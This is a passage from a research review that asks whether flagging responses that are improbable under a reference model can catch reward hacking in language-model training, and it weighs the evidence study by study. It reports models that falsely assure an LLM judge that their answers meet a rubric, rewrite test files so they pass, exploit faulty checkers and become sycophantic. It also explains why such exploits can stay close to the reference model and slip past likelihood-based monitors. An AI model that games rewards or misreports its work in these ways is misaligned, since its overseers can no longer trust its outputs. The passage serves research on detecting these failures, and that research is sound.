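| Qwen-3-8B | 82.5% | 0.65 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 83.4% | 1.36 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 91.1% | 0.83 |
| Qwen-3-30B-Thinking | 92.3% | 0.77 |

The rank correlation between accuracy and surprisal is 0.77. Six sources are too few to make that number reliable, but its direction fits the objection. The least and most accurate sources differ in surprisal by 0.22 nats per token, which adds up to 440 nats over a 2,000-token solution.

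How surprising an answer is depends on more than its quality. GPT-OSS-20B is about as accurate as Qwen-3-8B, yet its solutions are twice as surprising. Yang and colleagues suggest that models from distant families use unfamiliar patterns of reasoning. Flagging answers for high surprisal would therefore partly detect whose style they follow.

Wu and colleagues made a similar measurement with solutions by DeepSeek-R1 and Claude Sonnet 4, using the base model that ProRL started from as the reference. On AIME24 problems that the base model could solve and ProRL could not, the perplexity of the solutions was 1.24 for DeepSeek-R1 and 1.70 for Claude, or 0.2 and 0.5 nats per token. On problems that neither the base model nor ProRL solved, it rose to 1.82 and 8.76, or 0.6 and 2.2 nats per token. Surprisal was therefore highest on the problems that the reference model could not solve, where a good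 answer would be most valuable. However, some of the solutions to those problems may be wrong, which would make them poor examples of better answers. DeepSeek-R1's values are probably lower because the base model was distilled from its output.

In the same experiment, training made such solutions more probable. On problems from the Olympiad set that only ProRL solved, the perplexity of DeepSeek-R1's solutions fell from 1.41 under the base model to 1.28 under ProRL, and that of Claude's fell from 1.65 to 1.38. These drops correspond to log-ratios of roughly 0.10 and 0.18 nats per token, or 100 and 180 nats over 1,000 tokens. ProRL didn't write these solutions, so the log-ratios aren't contributions to its KL divergence, but they suggest that when training adds an ability, stronger models' solutions can gain log-ratios as large as those the flag is supposed to catch.

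A reference model can assign high probability to text from a far more capable system, provided the text reads like the model's own output. *I Learn Better If You Speak My Language* (2024) measured perplexity under two chat models, Mistral-7B and Llama-2-13B. Answers by GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 had lower perplexity than human-written answers to the same questions.

### Useful rare tokens

The comparisons so far average over whole answers, which can hide a few rare words that matter. In *Low-probability Tokens Sustain Exploration in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Reward*, Huang, Xu and colleagues (2025) studied what they call reasoning sparks, words such as "wait", "perhaps" and "alternatively" that often open a new line of reasoning. At the first step of training Qwen3-14B, when the policy was still almost identical to the base model, these words were common among the 1% of tokens with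 the lowest probability, as were stray line breaks and scraps of formatting.

Their method, Lp-Reg, tries to protect the sparks without protecting the noise. At each position it discards every token whose probability is below 2% of the most probable token's, and rescales the remaining probabilities to sum to 1. It then penalises the policy for moving away from this filtered distribution, but only at tokens that meet three conditions:

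- the token is among the least probable in the batch (the lowest 1% for the 14-billion-parameter model);
- it survived the filter;
- it appeared in an answer that scored below the average for its group.

The last condition matters because a useful "wait" will sometimes appear in an answer that fails for other reasons, and ordinary training then makes the word rarer.

With Lp-Reg, the model averaged 60.17% on five mathematics benchmarks, compared with 57.51% for the next best method and 57.43% for plain GRPO. A general bonus for randomness, which also makes noise more frequent, reduced accuracy to 50.40%. When Huang and colleagues removed the filter, so that noise received the same protection as the sparks, training collapsed.

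The filter keeps only tokens whose surprisal is at most 3.9 nats above that of the most probable token. If the most probable token has a probability of 0.5, the limit is 4.6 nats, well below the 9.2 nats at which Dai and colleagues called a token unsupported. A check that flags any response containing a token above 9.2 nats would therefore rarely flag one for a useful "wait".

A flag on the sum is more likely to catch good answers by mistake. Huang and colleagues observed that plain GRPO pushes words like "wait" towards high probabilities. If training raises "wait" from 2% to 50% at the points where it appears, each use adds 3.2 nats to the sum, so ten self-checks in one answer add 32.

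Yang and colleagues use a related method to separate useful from useless unfamiliar text, based on each token's rank among all the tokens the model could have written. In their simulation, text following a minor but familiar pattern had an average token probability of 0.10 and an average rank of 4.3. Text from an unrelated distribution had nearly the same average probability, 0.08, but an average rank of 11.6. Across five student models, the ratio of mean rank to mean surprisal predicted how much a student learned from a set of solutions, with an average rank correlation of 0.86.

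Neither result is about reward hacking. Huang and colleagues measured probabilities under the policy in training, not a frozen reference model, and the noise they studied came from random sampling that no reward had encouraged. They also found that sparks and irrelevant words differed only in average probability, and they say that no threshold separates the two perfectly. A learned exploit could consist entirely of high-ranking tokens.

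### Training without the penalty

Several developers have dropped the KL penalty, which they would have little reason to do if good answers never strayed far from the reference model. *DAPO* (2025), a widely copied recipe for RLVR, has no KL term in its objective, and *UloRL* (2025) follows it in leaving the term out. Yue and colleagues also left it out when comparing algorithms, explaining that the penalty constrains what the model can learn. When they restored it with a weight of only 0.001, pass@1 stayed about the same but pass@128 was much lower.

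The practice isn't universal, since ProRL keeps the penalty. It also doesn't show that the best answers are far from the reference model. These recipes mostly rely on rewards that a program checks, which are harder to exploit than a learned reward model, so their developers had less need for the penalty's protection. The main consequence for the flag is that developers have to compute the scores separately, because a run without the penalty doesn't need to load the reference model.

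### Good summaries at a high KL divergence

The evidence for learned rewards is thinner, but one experiment produced a good policy far from its reference model. In *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF*, Xu, Kang and colleagues (2025) started with an ordinary reward model for summaries of Reddit posts. They repeatedly sampled 64 summaries per post, picked the one the reward model scored highest, and trained the reward model to score that summary lower relative to the reference model's summaries, while still predicting the human preferences in its training data. This training makes the reward model pessimistic about responses it would otherwise overrate.

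They then trained policies with PPO against both reward models, with and without a KL penalty. A separate language model compared the policies' summaries with human-written ones. The reference model's summaries won 25.6% of these comparisons.

| Reward model | KL penalty | KL divergence (nats) | Win rate against human summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Yes | 9.2 | 40.2% |
| Pessimistic | Yes | 11.6 | 36.0% |
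| Pessimistic | No | 114.0 | 40.8% |
| Ordinary | No | 192.6 | 7.2% |

The policy at 114 nats is clearly better than the reference model, but a threshold of 50 nats on the log-ratio would flag nearly all of its responses. Dai and colleagues also found that gold reward can keep rising at large KL divergences, and Xu and colleagues conclude that the usual penalty excludes good policies.

In the top row of the table, ordinary PPO with a penalty reached almost the same win rate at 9.2 nats, which complicates that conclusion. By this measure, the distant policy's extra 105 nats added very little quality, although in direct comparisons it did beat every baseline, by margins from negligible to large. Most of its log-ratio is probably harmless drift, which the flag can't separate from improvement or hacking.

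A higher threshold would separate the two unpenalised policies. If log-ratios were normally distributed with a variance of twice the mean, as in the earlier example, a threshold of 150 nats would flag about 98% of the hacked policy's summaries and under 1% of the good policy's. But nobody could have chosen 150 without first knowing the win rates. The experiment also covers only one small model on one task.

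### What the source of an improvement implies

The objection to the flag is therefore weak where training sharpens something the reference model could already do. Being correct then adds at most a few nats to the log-ratio, so a much larger value needs another explanation, such as drift in wording or an exploit. The objection is strong where training adds something new, for instance by imitating a more capable model or combining steps that the reference model seldom combines, because good answers can then be as improbable as bad ones. When a program can check the answers, developers can tell roughly which case applies by sampling the reference model on the same prompts and counting its successes. However, sharpening can also strengthen an exploit that the reference model already produces, and the flag would then have little to detect.

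## Exploits that the reference model finds ordinary

Some exploits are responses that the reference model already generates. Best-of-$n$ sampling is the extreme case, because every response it returns comes from the reference model.

### The limit on best-of-n

In best-of-$n$ sampling, a developer draws $n$ responses to a prompt from the reference model and keeps the one with the highest proxy reward. This can return a particular response $y$ only if at least one of the $n$ draws produces it, and the chance of that is at most $n$ times the chance for a single draw. If $\pi_n$ is the resulting policy, then

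$$\pi_n(y|x)\le n\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x),\qquad\text{so}\qquad \log\frac{\pi_n(y|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)}\le\log n.$$

At $n=16$, no response can have a log-ratio above 2.8 nats, however badly the reward model overrates it. This differs from the case of heavy-tailed reward errors, where the average KL divergence was small even though individual exploits had large log-ratios.

The average is lower still. Let $u$ be the share of the reference model's responses that score no higher than $y$. If every individual response is rare, the log-ratio of $y$ is close to $\log n+(n-1)\log u$. The winner has the largest $u$ of the $n$ draws, and the logarithm of that maximum averages $-1/n$, which gives

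$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi_n\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})\le\log n-\frac{n-1}{n}.$$

The right-hand side is 1.8 nats at $n=16$. *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) proves that it is only an upper bound on the divergence, though many papers had treated it as exact. If a prompt has two equally likely answers, for example, the true divergence never exceeds 0.69 nats, while the formula grows without limit as $n$ increases.

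Under best-of-$n$ sampling, as with the optimal policy for a penalised reward, the log-ratio only repeats the ranking by proxy reward. Surprisal does little better when $n$ is small. By the same argument as above, a threshold that marks the most surprising 0.1% of the reference model's own responses marks at most 1.6% of best-of-16 winners, even if most of those winners are exploits. At $n=1{,}000$ this bound reaches 100%, so surprisal could still catch rare exploits in a very large search.

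### Reward hacking without training

Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025) show in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* that reward hacking happens within these limits. They prove, under simplifying assumptions, that the average gold reward has at most one turning point as $n$ grows, so it can rise and then fall, fall and then rise, rise throughout, or fall throughout.

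In their simplest example, the proxy rewards of the reference model's responses are spread evenly between 0 and 1. The gold reward of a response with proxy reward $x$ is proportional to $x^{12}(1-x)$, which rises until $x$ is about 0.92 and then falls to zero at $x = 1$. Their formula for the average gold reward gives the values below, scaled so that the best possible response scores 1.

| $n$ | Highest possible log-ratio (nats) | KL divergence (nats) | Average proxy reward | Average gold reward |
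|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.19 |
| 4 | 1.4 | 0.6 | 0.80 | 0.50 |
| 12 | 2.5 | 1.6 | 0.92 | 0.68 |
| 80 | 4.4 | 3.4 | 0.99 | 0.32 |
| 1,000 | 6.9 | 5.9 | 1.00 | 0.03 |

Beyond 156 samples, the winner is on average worse than an unselected response from the reference model. At 156 samples, the highest possible log-ratio is only 5.1 nats.

Khalaf and colleagues also tested real models. They used a public set of 12,600 responses per prompt, written by a fine-tuned Pythia model with 1.4 billion parameters. They took gold scores from an established reward model and trained much smaller proxies on 10,000 to 80,000 of its preferences. In some runs the gold reward rose and then fell as $n$ grew, and in others it fell from the start. Reward hacking was more pronounced with 25% label noise and with less training data. Even a search through all 12,600 responses can't produce a log-ratio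 above 9.4 nats for a whole response, about the surprisal at which Dai and colleagues called a single token unsupported. Khalaf and colleagues didn't apply the flag, but this limit holds for any reward model.

Huang, Block and colleagues (2025) prove in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* that best-of-$n$ suffers from reward hacking when $n$ is large. Aminian, Shenfeld and colleagues (2025) point out in *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* that this result holds the reward model's error fixed. They recommend choosing among the $n$ responses at random, favoring those with higher rewards, and find that this helps most when the reward model is poor.

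A small $n$ is fairly safe if the proxy is good. Suppose the proxy rewards are normally distributed and have a correlation of 0.8 with the gold reward. Best-of-16 raises the average proxy reward by 1.77 standard deviations at a $\chi^2$ of at most 7.3, and Laidlaw and colleagues' theorem guarantees that the gold reward rises too. At $n=64$ the guarantee no longer applies. So for best-of-$n$, the number of samples is a more useful warning sign than the winner's log-ratio.

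The limit rises when developers train on the winning responses, as Llama 2's developers did. A model that perfectly imitates best-of-16 has log-ratios of at most 2.8 nats, but five rounds of this training, each starting from the previous round's model, raise the limit to 13.9 nats.

Reinforcement learning has no fixed limit, but it can only reinforce responses that the policy samples. If the reference model produces a kind of exploit less than once in a million attempts (a surprisal above 13.8 nats for the kind as a whole), a run of a million responses is unlikely to find it straight away. Training can reach rarer exploits in stages, as earlier updates make their parts more common. The first exploits it finds will therefore tend to be ones the reference model could have written by chance.

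### Habits that training makes more frequent

Many exploits are ordinary habits that the policy overuses. Suppose the reference model agrees with a user's mistaken claim 40% of the time, and training raises this to 90% because the reward model scores agreement higher. If nothing else changes, each agreeing response has a log-ratio of $\log(0.9/0.4)$, or 0.8 nats. Correct answers had small log-ratios in RLVR for the same reason.

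Extra length adds just as little divergence from the reference model. Suppose the reference model has a 10% chance of ending its answer after each sentence. A policy that always continues adds only 0.105 nats at each of these points, so ten extra sentences add about one nat if they read like the reference model's own writing.

Habits that recur within a response are easier to detect. If the reference model begins a sentence with self-praise 10% of the time and the policy does so 90% of the time, each instance adds 2.2 nats. Twenty add 44, which a threshold on the sum might catch.

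### Claims of compliance

In *OPD Before RL*, Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026) describe an exploit that probably began as such a habit. They trained models to answer science questions. Each question has a rubric that lists what a good answer should contain, and a language model, Qwen3-32B, judges whether the response meets each item. The proxy reward is the weighted share of items that the judge accepts.

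In one set-up, a larger teacher model saw the rubric and was told to write answers that maximised the score without mentioning the rubric. The student model learned to imitate these answers through supervised fine-tuning and then went through reinforcement learning. The alternative set-up replaced supervised fine-tuning with on-policy distillation, in which the student wrote its own answers and learned to match the teacher's next-token probabilities at each position.

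After 600 steps of reinforcement learning, the student that started from supervised fine-tuning mostly generated assurances to the judge that its answers were good. Its response to a request to derive a formula in statistical physics included claims that it had presented the derivation, that the answer was at least 7,000 words long and that it met the rubric criteria. The judge gave this response full marks, while a response from the other run that contained actual formulas scored 0.648.

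Wang and colleagues searched for such claims by keyword and phrase, then had the same judge regrade the matching responses, this time telling it not to accept a claim as evidence. They also examined a second run in which the teacher was not told to maximise the score. The student in that run learned to write outlines telling the reader what to "discuss" or "provide", so they searched for lists of such instructions instead.

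| Start of reinforcement learning | Responses matching the pattern | Original score | Score after regrading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 75.2% | 0.830 | 0.404 |
| On-policy distillation | 1.7% | 0.894 | 0.889 |
| Supervised fine-tuning, revised teacher instructions | 42.6% | 0.677 | 0.362 |

The pattern for outlines can also match legitimate step-by-step advice, but the drop in score after regrading suggests that much of the credit was unearned.

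Wang and colleagues suggest that the teacher's answers contained claims of compliance alongside real content, and that reinforcement learning then strengthened the claims because the judge accepted them as true. They didn't count the claims in the teacher's answers or measure any response's likelihood under the fine-tuned model, so we can only infer whether the flag would have missed this exploit. Raising the share of answers with such claims to 75.2% would add only 2.7 nats to each one's log-likelihood if the fine-tuned model's share was 5%, but 13.5 if it was one in a million. The contrast with on-policy distillation fits the higher starting share better, because the two runs used the same kind of reward and differed in what the student had learned beforehand.

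### Accuracy lost at a small KL divergence

Sahoo and Shenk (2026), in *Better Call Reward*, used a cruder proxy. They trained Qwen3-8B on yes-or-no legal questions and rewarded only the number of citations, the number of legal terms and the length of the response. The prompt told the model to end with "Answer: Yes" or "Answer: No", but the reward ignored the answer. Accuracy had already fallen at three early checkpoints in a run of 476 steps:

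| Training step | Approximate KL divergence | Proxy reward | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 0.00093 | −0.350 | 0.500 |
| 30 | 0.00198 | −0.342 | 0.440 |
| 45 | 0.00725 | −0.088 | 0.333 |

The accuracies come from 84 questions, so the whole fall is 14 fewer correct answers. There was only one training run, and random sampling of the answers adds more noise.

The KL values are also ambiguous, because they come from training logs and Sahoo and Shenk don't specify whether they are averages per token or per response. Pinsker's inequality limits the change in a success rate to $\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}/2}$. If 0.00725 nats were the value for a whole response, accuracy could differ from the reference model's by at most 6 percentage points on the same prompts. Accuracy fell by 17 points, so the logged value is probably per token, unless much of the fall is noise. Responses early in training were about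 136 tokens long, which would make the divergence about one nat per response, still far too small to stand out among ordinary responses.

By the end of training, accuracy on a larger set of 320 questions had fallen from 0.500 to 0.072, and the share of responses that gave an answer in the required form had fallen from 90.0% to 10.9%. Responses had grown to the 256-token limit, which probably cut off many of the final answer lines. Of the roughly 35 answers still in the required form, 65.7% were correct, so the model may not have lost much legal ability.

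The untrained model left out a properly formatted answer 10% of the time. Raising that to 89.1% requires a log-ratio of only 2.2 nats per response. The extra citations and legal terms would add to this, but most of the damage came from the missing answers, which the reference model already produced fairly often.

### Exploits that look like accidents

Some exploits come from reasoning that looks normal. EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, studied this in a project on predicting reward hacking. It fine-tuned GPT-OSS-20b on solutions that exploit deliberately faulty checkers for coding problems, then tested the model on ten other kinds of exploit. For example, one checker skips every test if the code contains a certain phrase, and another accepts any solution that runs slowly enough.

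The researchers searched the reasoning behind successful exploits for words such as "exploit", "cheat" and "bypass". At an early checkpoint, three of the four exploits contained no such word. That share fell to 62.5% of 56 exploits at a later checkpoint and 16.7% of 192 at one after that. The researchers describe the early exploits as accidental, because ordinary reasoning happened to end in code that the checker wrongly accepted. A reference model would probably not assign such reasoning a low likelihood, so any evidence for flagging the response would have to come from the code.

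EleutherAI also tested whether likelihood could give early warning of exploits. For each kind of exploit, the researchers tracked the log-probability of examples over the first few checkpoints and used the trend to predict whether the model would eventually use that exploit more than 10% of the time. The AUC (the same measure as the AUROC in the novelty-detection tests) was 0.50 at one cutoff and 0.45 at a later one, no better than chance. Their own method starts the model off with exploit-related reasoning, measures how often an exploit follows, and corrects for how improbable that reasoning was. It scored 0.90 and 1.00 at the same cutoffs.

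There were only 16 predictions. The task was easy because most of the negative cases came from models with no training on exploits, which makes the failure of log-probability more striking. But the experiment doesn't test the flag directly. The probabilities came from the model being trained, not from a fixed reference model, and the training was supervised fine-tuning, not reinforcement learning. The example exploits also followed the prompt directly, without the reasoning a model would normally write first.

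The same project shows that it is easy to overestimate how rare an exploit is. At the first checkpoint, EleutherAI's method estimated that the model would exploit a problem about three times in a billion attempts, but direct sampling gave a rate of about three in 10,000. These rates correspond to surprisals of 19.6 and 8.1 nats for exploits as a group. The estimate was too low because it covered only deliberate-looking reasoning, while the model was reaching exploits in other ways.

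### Exploits learned from the fine-tuning data

*Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan et al., 2026) directly tested whether supervised fine-tuning can prepare a model to hack. The model must combine given numbers to reach a target in an arithmetic puzzle. It writes its solution in one file and can edit the file that tests it. The proxy reward depends on whether the test passes, and the gold reward depends on whether the model solved the original puzzle.

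They collected about 16,000 solutions from OpenAI's o4-mini, which occasionally cheated when it couldn't find an answer. Following common practice, they kept the 15,599 solutions that passed the test. This filter couldn't remove cheating that passed the test, and about 1.2% of the remaining solutions were hacks.

Without this fine-tuning, only two of eight models learned to hack during reinforcement learning. After it, reinforcement learning raised the hacking rates of Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-8B from near zero to above 96%, but Llama 3.1 8B still almost never hacked. In a separate test on three smaller models, Khalifa and colleagues kept the dataset at 2,000 examples and varied the share of hacks. Hacking began later when the share was 5% than when it was 10% or 20%.

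Fine-tuning also seems to have influenced which exploit the models used. The fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B almost always rewrote the test so it would pass. Qwen2.5-3B, which learned to hack through reinforcement learning alone, instead changed the target number to one it could reach.

Khalifa and colleagues didn't measure likelihood under the fine-tuned model. If that model hacked at the same 1.2% rate as its training data, a policy that hacks 96% of the time would give each hack a log-ratio of about 4.4 nats. If it hacked only once in 10,000 responses, the log-ratio would be 9.2 nats. Over a long response, ordinary changes in wording could obscure a log-ratio of either size.

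The flag detects rarity under the reference model, so it misses exploits that this model learned to write from its supervised fine-tuning data. Using the model from before fine-tuning as the reference might make those exploits look rare again, but it would do the same for everything else the model learned in fine-tuning, including how to write a good answer.

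## How well the flag separates hacked from improved responses

The flag's value depends on how often it misses exploits, how often it marks good answers, and how common exploits and improvements are.

### A worked example

Suppose a policy writes 10,000 responses and we know what kind each one is. All the numbers here are invented.

| Kind of response | Number | Share flagged | Flags |
|---|---|---|---|
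| Exploits | 200 | 60% | 120 |
| Improvements | 1,500 | 30% | 450 |
| Ordinary responses | 8,300 | 2% | 166 |
| All | 10,000 | 7.4% | 736 |

Only 16% of the flagged responses are exploits, and 61% are improvements. If the flag marked 3% of the improvements instead of 30%, it would mark 331 responses in total, and 36% of them would be exploits.

False alarms among ordinary responses matter less. Restricting the flag to high-reward responses should remove many of them, given the +0.38 correlation between reward and log-probability in Tan and colleagues' experiment. But removing all 166 would raise the share of exploits among flagged responses only to 21%, because improved responses also have high rewards and would stay flagged.

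The flag still helps someone searching for exploits, since the 736 flagged responses include 120 exploits and a random sample of the same size would contain about 15. How much it helps depends mainly on how often it flags improvements. Detector accuracy is usually reported in a way that hides this rate, by pooling improvements with ordinary responses. The pooled false-alarm rate would be 6.3% in the first case and 2.2% in the second, and both look good next to a detection rate of 60%. A test of the flag therefore has to compare exploits with improvements directly, which the closest published tests do only in part.

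### Hacked and improved policies in Wordle

The fullest of these tests is *A gated Wordle testbed for hacking-vs-benign attribution from logs*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong. It examines whether records of an old policy's behaviour can show that a new policy is hacking its reward and hasn't merely changed.

In Wordle, a player has six attempts to guess a secret word. After each guess, green tiles mark letters in the right place, and yellow tiles mark letters that belong elsewhere. The player here was Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, a very small language model. It chose from only 156 words, few enough for the author to compute the exact probability of every guess.

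All the policies descend from one starting model, fine-tuned on 24,000 examples from a scripted teacher that favours words consistent with the clues. Training this model with GRPO, mainly rewarding solved games, produced a logging policy that takes the place of the reference model. In its 2,000 recorded games, the logging policy guessed at random 15% of the time, so every word had a probability of at least about 0.15/156, or 0.001, and a surprisal of at most about 6.9 nats.

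The proxy reward gave more points for yellow tiles than for green ones. The gold reward was higher when the player solved the game in fewer turns. A policy counted as hacked if its proxy reward was higher than the starting model's and its gold reward was lower.

The first measure is the effective sample size, which reflects the overall distance between two policies. Each recorded game gets a weight $w$, the probability of its guesses under the new policy divided by their probability under the logging policy. For $n$ games, the usual formula is

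$$\text{ESS}=\frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{n\sum_i w_i^2}.$$

This value equals 1 when the policies are identical and falls towards zero when a few games carry nearly all the weight. With many games, it approaches $1/(1+\chi^2)$, where $\chi^2$ is the divergence in Laidlaw and colleagues' theorem. The author decided in advance not to trust estimates from the records when the value was below 0.05.

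The second measure, here called the floor share, is the share of the new policy's guesses that have only about the minimum exploration probability under the logging policy, meaning words it would almost never choose except at random. The floor share is closer to the flag than the first measure is, because it amounts to a threshold of about 6.9 nats on each guess's negative log probability.

| Policy | Change in rewards | Effective sample size | Floor share |
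|---|---|---|---|
| Benign drift | Little change in either | 0.64 | 0.05 |
| Trained on the flawed proxy, not hacked | Little change in either | 0.48 | 0.02 |
| Improver | Both higher | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| Degraded | Both lower | 0.12 | 0.12 |
| Neutral | Proxy higher, gold unchanged | 0.00 | 0.12 |
| Hacked, solves more games | Proxy higher, gold slightly lower | 0.00 | 0.15 |
| Hacked, light version | Proxy higher, gold much lower | 0.00 | 0.16 |
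| Hacked, severe version | Proxy higher, gold lowest | 0.00 | 0.15 |

The effective sample size doesn't separate good changes from bad ones. The improver roughly doubled the gold reward, but its effective sample size falls below the 0.05 limit, as it does for the hacked policies. The degraded policy stays above the limit.

The floor share does better. The improver was far from the logging policy overall, but it nearly always chose words the logging policy might also have chosen. If language models behaved the same way, a threshold on single tokens would flag few improvements, even those with a large summed log-ratio.

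The floor share describes a whole policy, but we can roughly convert it into a flag on single games. Suppose the flag marks any game with at least one improbable guess, each game has five guesses, and improbable guesses occur independently. The flag would then mark 56% of games from a hacked policy with a floor share of 0.15, 5% of the improver's games, and 23% of games from the benign drift. The improver's rate is close to the favourable case in the worked example, but the rate for benign drift is far above 2%.

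Even this conversion doesn't give the number of exploits, because a hacked policy also plays good games. The hacked policy that solved more games did at least as well as the starting model on about 65% of the secret words.

### A comparison at equal distance

A hacked policy may look different from a benign one only because it has moved further from the logging policy. To control for this, the author compared the hacked policy that solved more games with a benign policy at a similar distance. This benign policy was the drift policy with its sampling temperature lowered to 0.8, which brought the variance of its weights to 0.84 times the hacked policy's. It was better than the logging policy, with a gold reward of 0.347 compared with 0.256.

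The author then split the 2,000 games into 20 groups and computed six statistics for each policy in every group: the effective sample size, the entropy of the weights, the share of the total weight in the top 1% of games, the estimated proxy reward, the largest weight and the variance. The first three separated the two policies perfectly.

Under a rule fixed in advance, a statistic had to separate hacked from improved responses and also correlate more strongly with the gap between estimated proxy and gold rewards than with the variance of the weights, by a margin of 0.15. None of the six statistics passed. The effective sample size came closest, with a correlation of 0.44 when it needed 0.50.

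This negative result is uncertain. The author estimated the reward gap from the same weights, which were unreliable for the hacked policy, and the match in distance is also doubtful. The unnormalised weights gave an estimate of 0.19 for the hacked policy's proxy reward, but the measured value was 0.52. The recorded games therefore probably contain little of what that policy does, in which case the variance of their weights understates how far it has moved. If so, the three perfect separations may still reflect distance rather than hacking.

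The floor share was not one of the six statistics, so it has not faced this test.

### Other explanations for the floor share

The floor share ranked all three hacked policies above all three benign ones, but with so few policies, an uninformative measure would do the same one time in 20. The author made no prediction about it beforehand and describes the pattern as a candidate, not a detector. The study uses one small model, and these measurements use one random seed.

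The hacked policies aren't independent of one another either, because they were all trained to imitate a second scripted teacher, which chose words for their expected proxy reward. The author used imitation because seven attempts to produce a hacked policy with GRPO had failed, including one without a KL penalty. In the sixth, the policy began to drag out its games to collect more yellow tiles, but it had gone back to normal play by the end of training. Imitation can teach a policy words that it would hardly ever have tried by itself, so exploits that emerge from reinforcement learning could have a lower floor share.

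All the hacked policies also exploited the same flawed proxy. The teacher subtracted points from any word that might be the answer, because solving the game would end it. The logging policy had learned to prefer exactly those words, so a high floor share follows almost directly from the design of the exploit. An exploit that involved doing something familiar more often would not produce a high floor share. The author doesn't know whether such an exploit could exist in Wordle, but they probably exist in language models, as the examples of agreeing with users and claiming compliance suggest.

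The neutral policy gives the clearest evidence that the floor share measures something other than harm. It first met the test for hacking, when its gold reward fell by 0.051, but the author withdrew that result after two repeat training runs produced changes of −0.002 and +0.002. Its floor share was 0.12, the same as the degraded policy's, although its gold reward was essentially unchanged. It had imitated the proxy-seeking teacher for the first four turns of each game, so the floor share may reflect how much of that teacher's vocabulary a policy has picked up.

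The improver learned from another 24,000 examples by the same scripted teacher that had trained the starting model, so its choice of words was bound to be likely under that model. A good player with different habits might have had a high floor share, just as correct solutions from unrelated models were less likely in the mathematics experiments. The improver's floor share of 0.01 shows that an improved model can be far from the starting model overall and still use moves that were likely under it, but not that improved models usually do.

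### Earlier tests on whole policies

Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) had earlier used distance from a trusted policy to detect reward hacking, treating it as an anomaly detection problem in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*. They trained policies of different sizes to control traffic or set pandemic restrictions in simulators with flawed proxy rewards. Laidlaw and colleagues' example of the car that stops on the on-ramp comes from one of these simulators.

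One of the three labelled each policy as acceptable or problematic by its gold reward and left out the unclear cases. Each detector then predicted these labels from the policy's distance to a trusted policy, a small or medium-sized model with acceptable but not maximal reward. To measure the distance, it ran the tested policy, compared the two policies' probabilities for the next action at regular intervals using either the Jensen–Shannon divergence or the Hellinger distance, and took the mean or the range of the results. The last three columns of the table give the AUROC for each detector.

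| Task and flaw in the proxy | Policies | Problematic | Mean Jensen–Shannon | Mean Hellinger | Range of Hellinger |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Merging traffic, wrong weights on the goals | 10 | 7 | 0.810 | 0.810 | 0.762 |
| Merging traffic, speed measured only near the merge | 16 | 9 | 0.746 | 0.746 | 0.571 |
| Merging traffic, speed in place of journey time | 23 | 7 | 0.527 | 0.554 | 0.714 |
| Traffic bottleneck, wrong weights on the goals | 12 | 9 | 0.889 | 0.889 | 0.741 |
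| Pandemic, political cost ignored | 13 | 6 | 0.452 | 0.595 | 0.881 |

Every detector fell below 0.6 on at least one task, and none was best on every task. On the pandemic task, the range did well but the means did badly, perhaps because of the same dilution that affects a mean over tokens. A developer who didn't know the flaw in advance couldn't have known which detector to choose.

The samples are also tiny. With seven problematic policies and three acceptable ones, the AUROC is computed from 21 pairs, so reversing the order of one pair changes it by 0.048. As in the Wordle study, the detectors were tested on policies, not single responses.

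### What a penalty on distance removes

Later work on these simulators used distance mainly as a penalty during training. Laidlaw and colleagues tried penalising differences in the situations that two policies reach and differences in their actions. Penalising situations gave a better gold reward in every environment they tried. In some environments, they found it hard to tune the action penalty to prevent hacking while still allowing improvement. The distinction disappears for a single response to a prompt, because the response doesn't affect which prompt comes next.

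These penalties depend on a fairly good reference policy. According to *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025), staying close to a weak reference limits the gold reward, while loosening the penalty lets the policy exploit the proxy. The flag probably has the same problem, because good behaviour is less likely under a weak reference model.

*Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* (Beigi, Jin and colleagues, 2026) compares language models trained with and without a KL penalty in settings prone to known exploits. The comparison gives a rough idea of how evenly distance from the reference model flags exploits and real gains. The table shows the results for Llama-3.1-8B.

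| Measure | SFT model | PPO | PPO with KL penalty | Share of the rise that the penalty removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy rate | 34.1% | 67.6% | 53.8% | 41% |
| Helpfulness in the same setting | 44.8 | 79.2 | 70.1 | 26% |
| Rate of gaming the tests in coding | 3.8% | 56.9% | 43.7% | 25% |
| Correct programs at the first attempt | 31.6% | 37.1% | 34.8% | 42% |

The training penalty removed more of the exploit than of the gain for sycophancy, but more of the gain for coding. The other two models tested show the same pattern, with similar percentages. If exploits were reliably further from the SFT model than improvements, we would expect the penalty to cut exploits more in both settings, though a training penalty is only indirect evidence of how well a flag would work.

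The KL penalty did not fail in these settings simply because exploits were inseparable from gains, since another method could separate them. Beigi and colleagues trained a classifier on the reward model's internal representations and used it to reduce suspicious rewards. Sycophancy fell to 36.4%, with helpfulness at 78.6, and gaming fell to 18.4%, with 38.4% of programs correct.

### Outliers among single responses

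*Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) tests single responses against the SFT model's output using a reward model's internal representations instead of likelihood. These representations are compressed, which is meant to keep only information that helps predict preferences. The method fits a normal distribution to the representations of SFT responses. For each response from the trained policy, it then calculates the probability that an SFT response would lie at least as far from the centre, and treats a probability below a threshold such as 0.01 as a sign of hacking.

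Hacked responses were further from the SFT model's responses than normal responses from trained policies were, and the share of outliers rose as hacking emerged. This fairly directly supports the idea that hacked responses are unusual by the SFT model's standards. It doesn't show that they could be identified by their likelihood, because a representation built around preferences probably ignores much of the harmless drift in wording that inflates a log-ratio.

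Wang and colleagues argue in their survey of reward hacking that measures based on output probabilities are insufficient for detection, because KL divergence does not distinguish between kinds of departure from the reference model and a policy can adopt a sycophantic tone while raising KL only slightly. They do not present a test of this argument, but the Wordle result for overall distance agrees with it.

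### How other detectors perform

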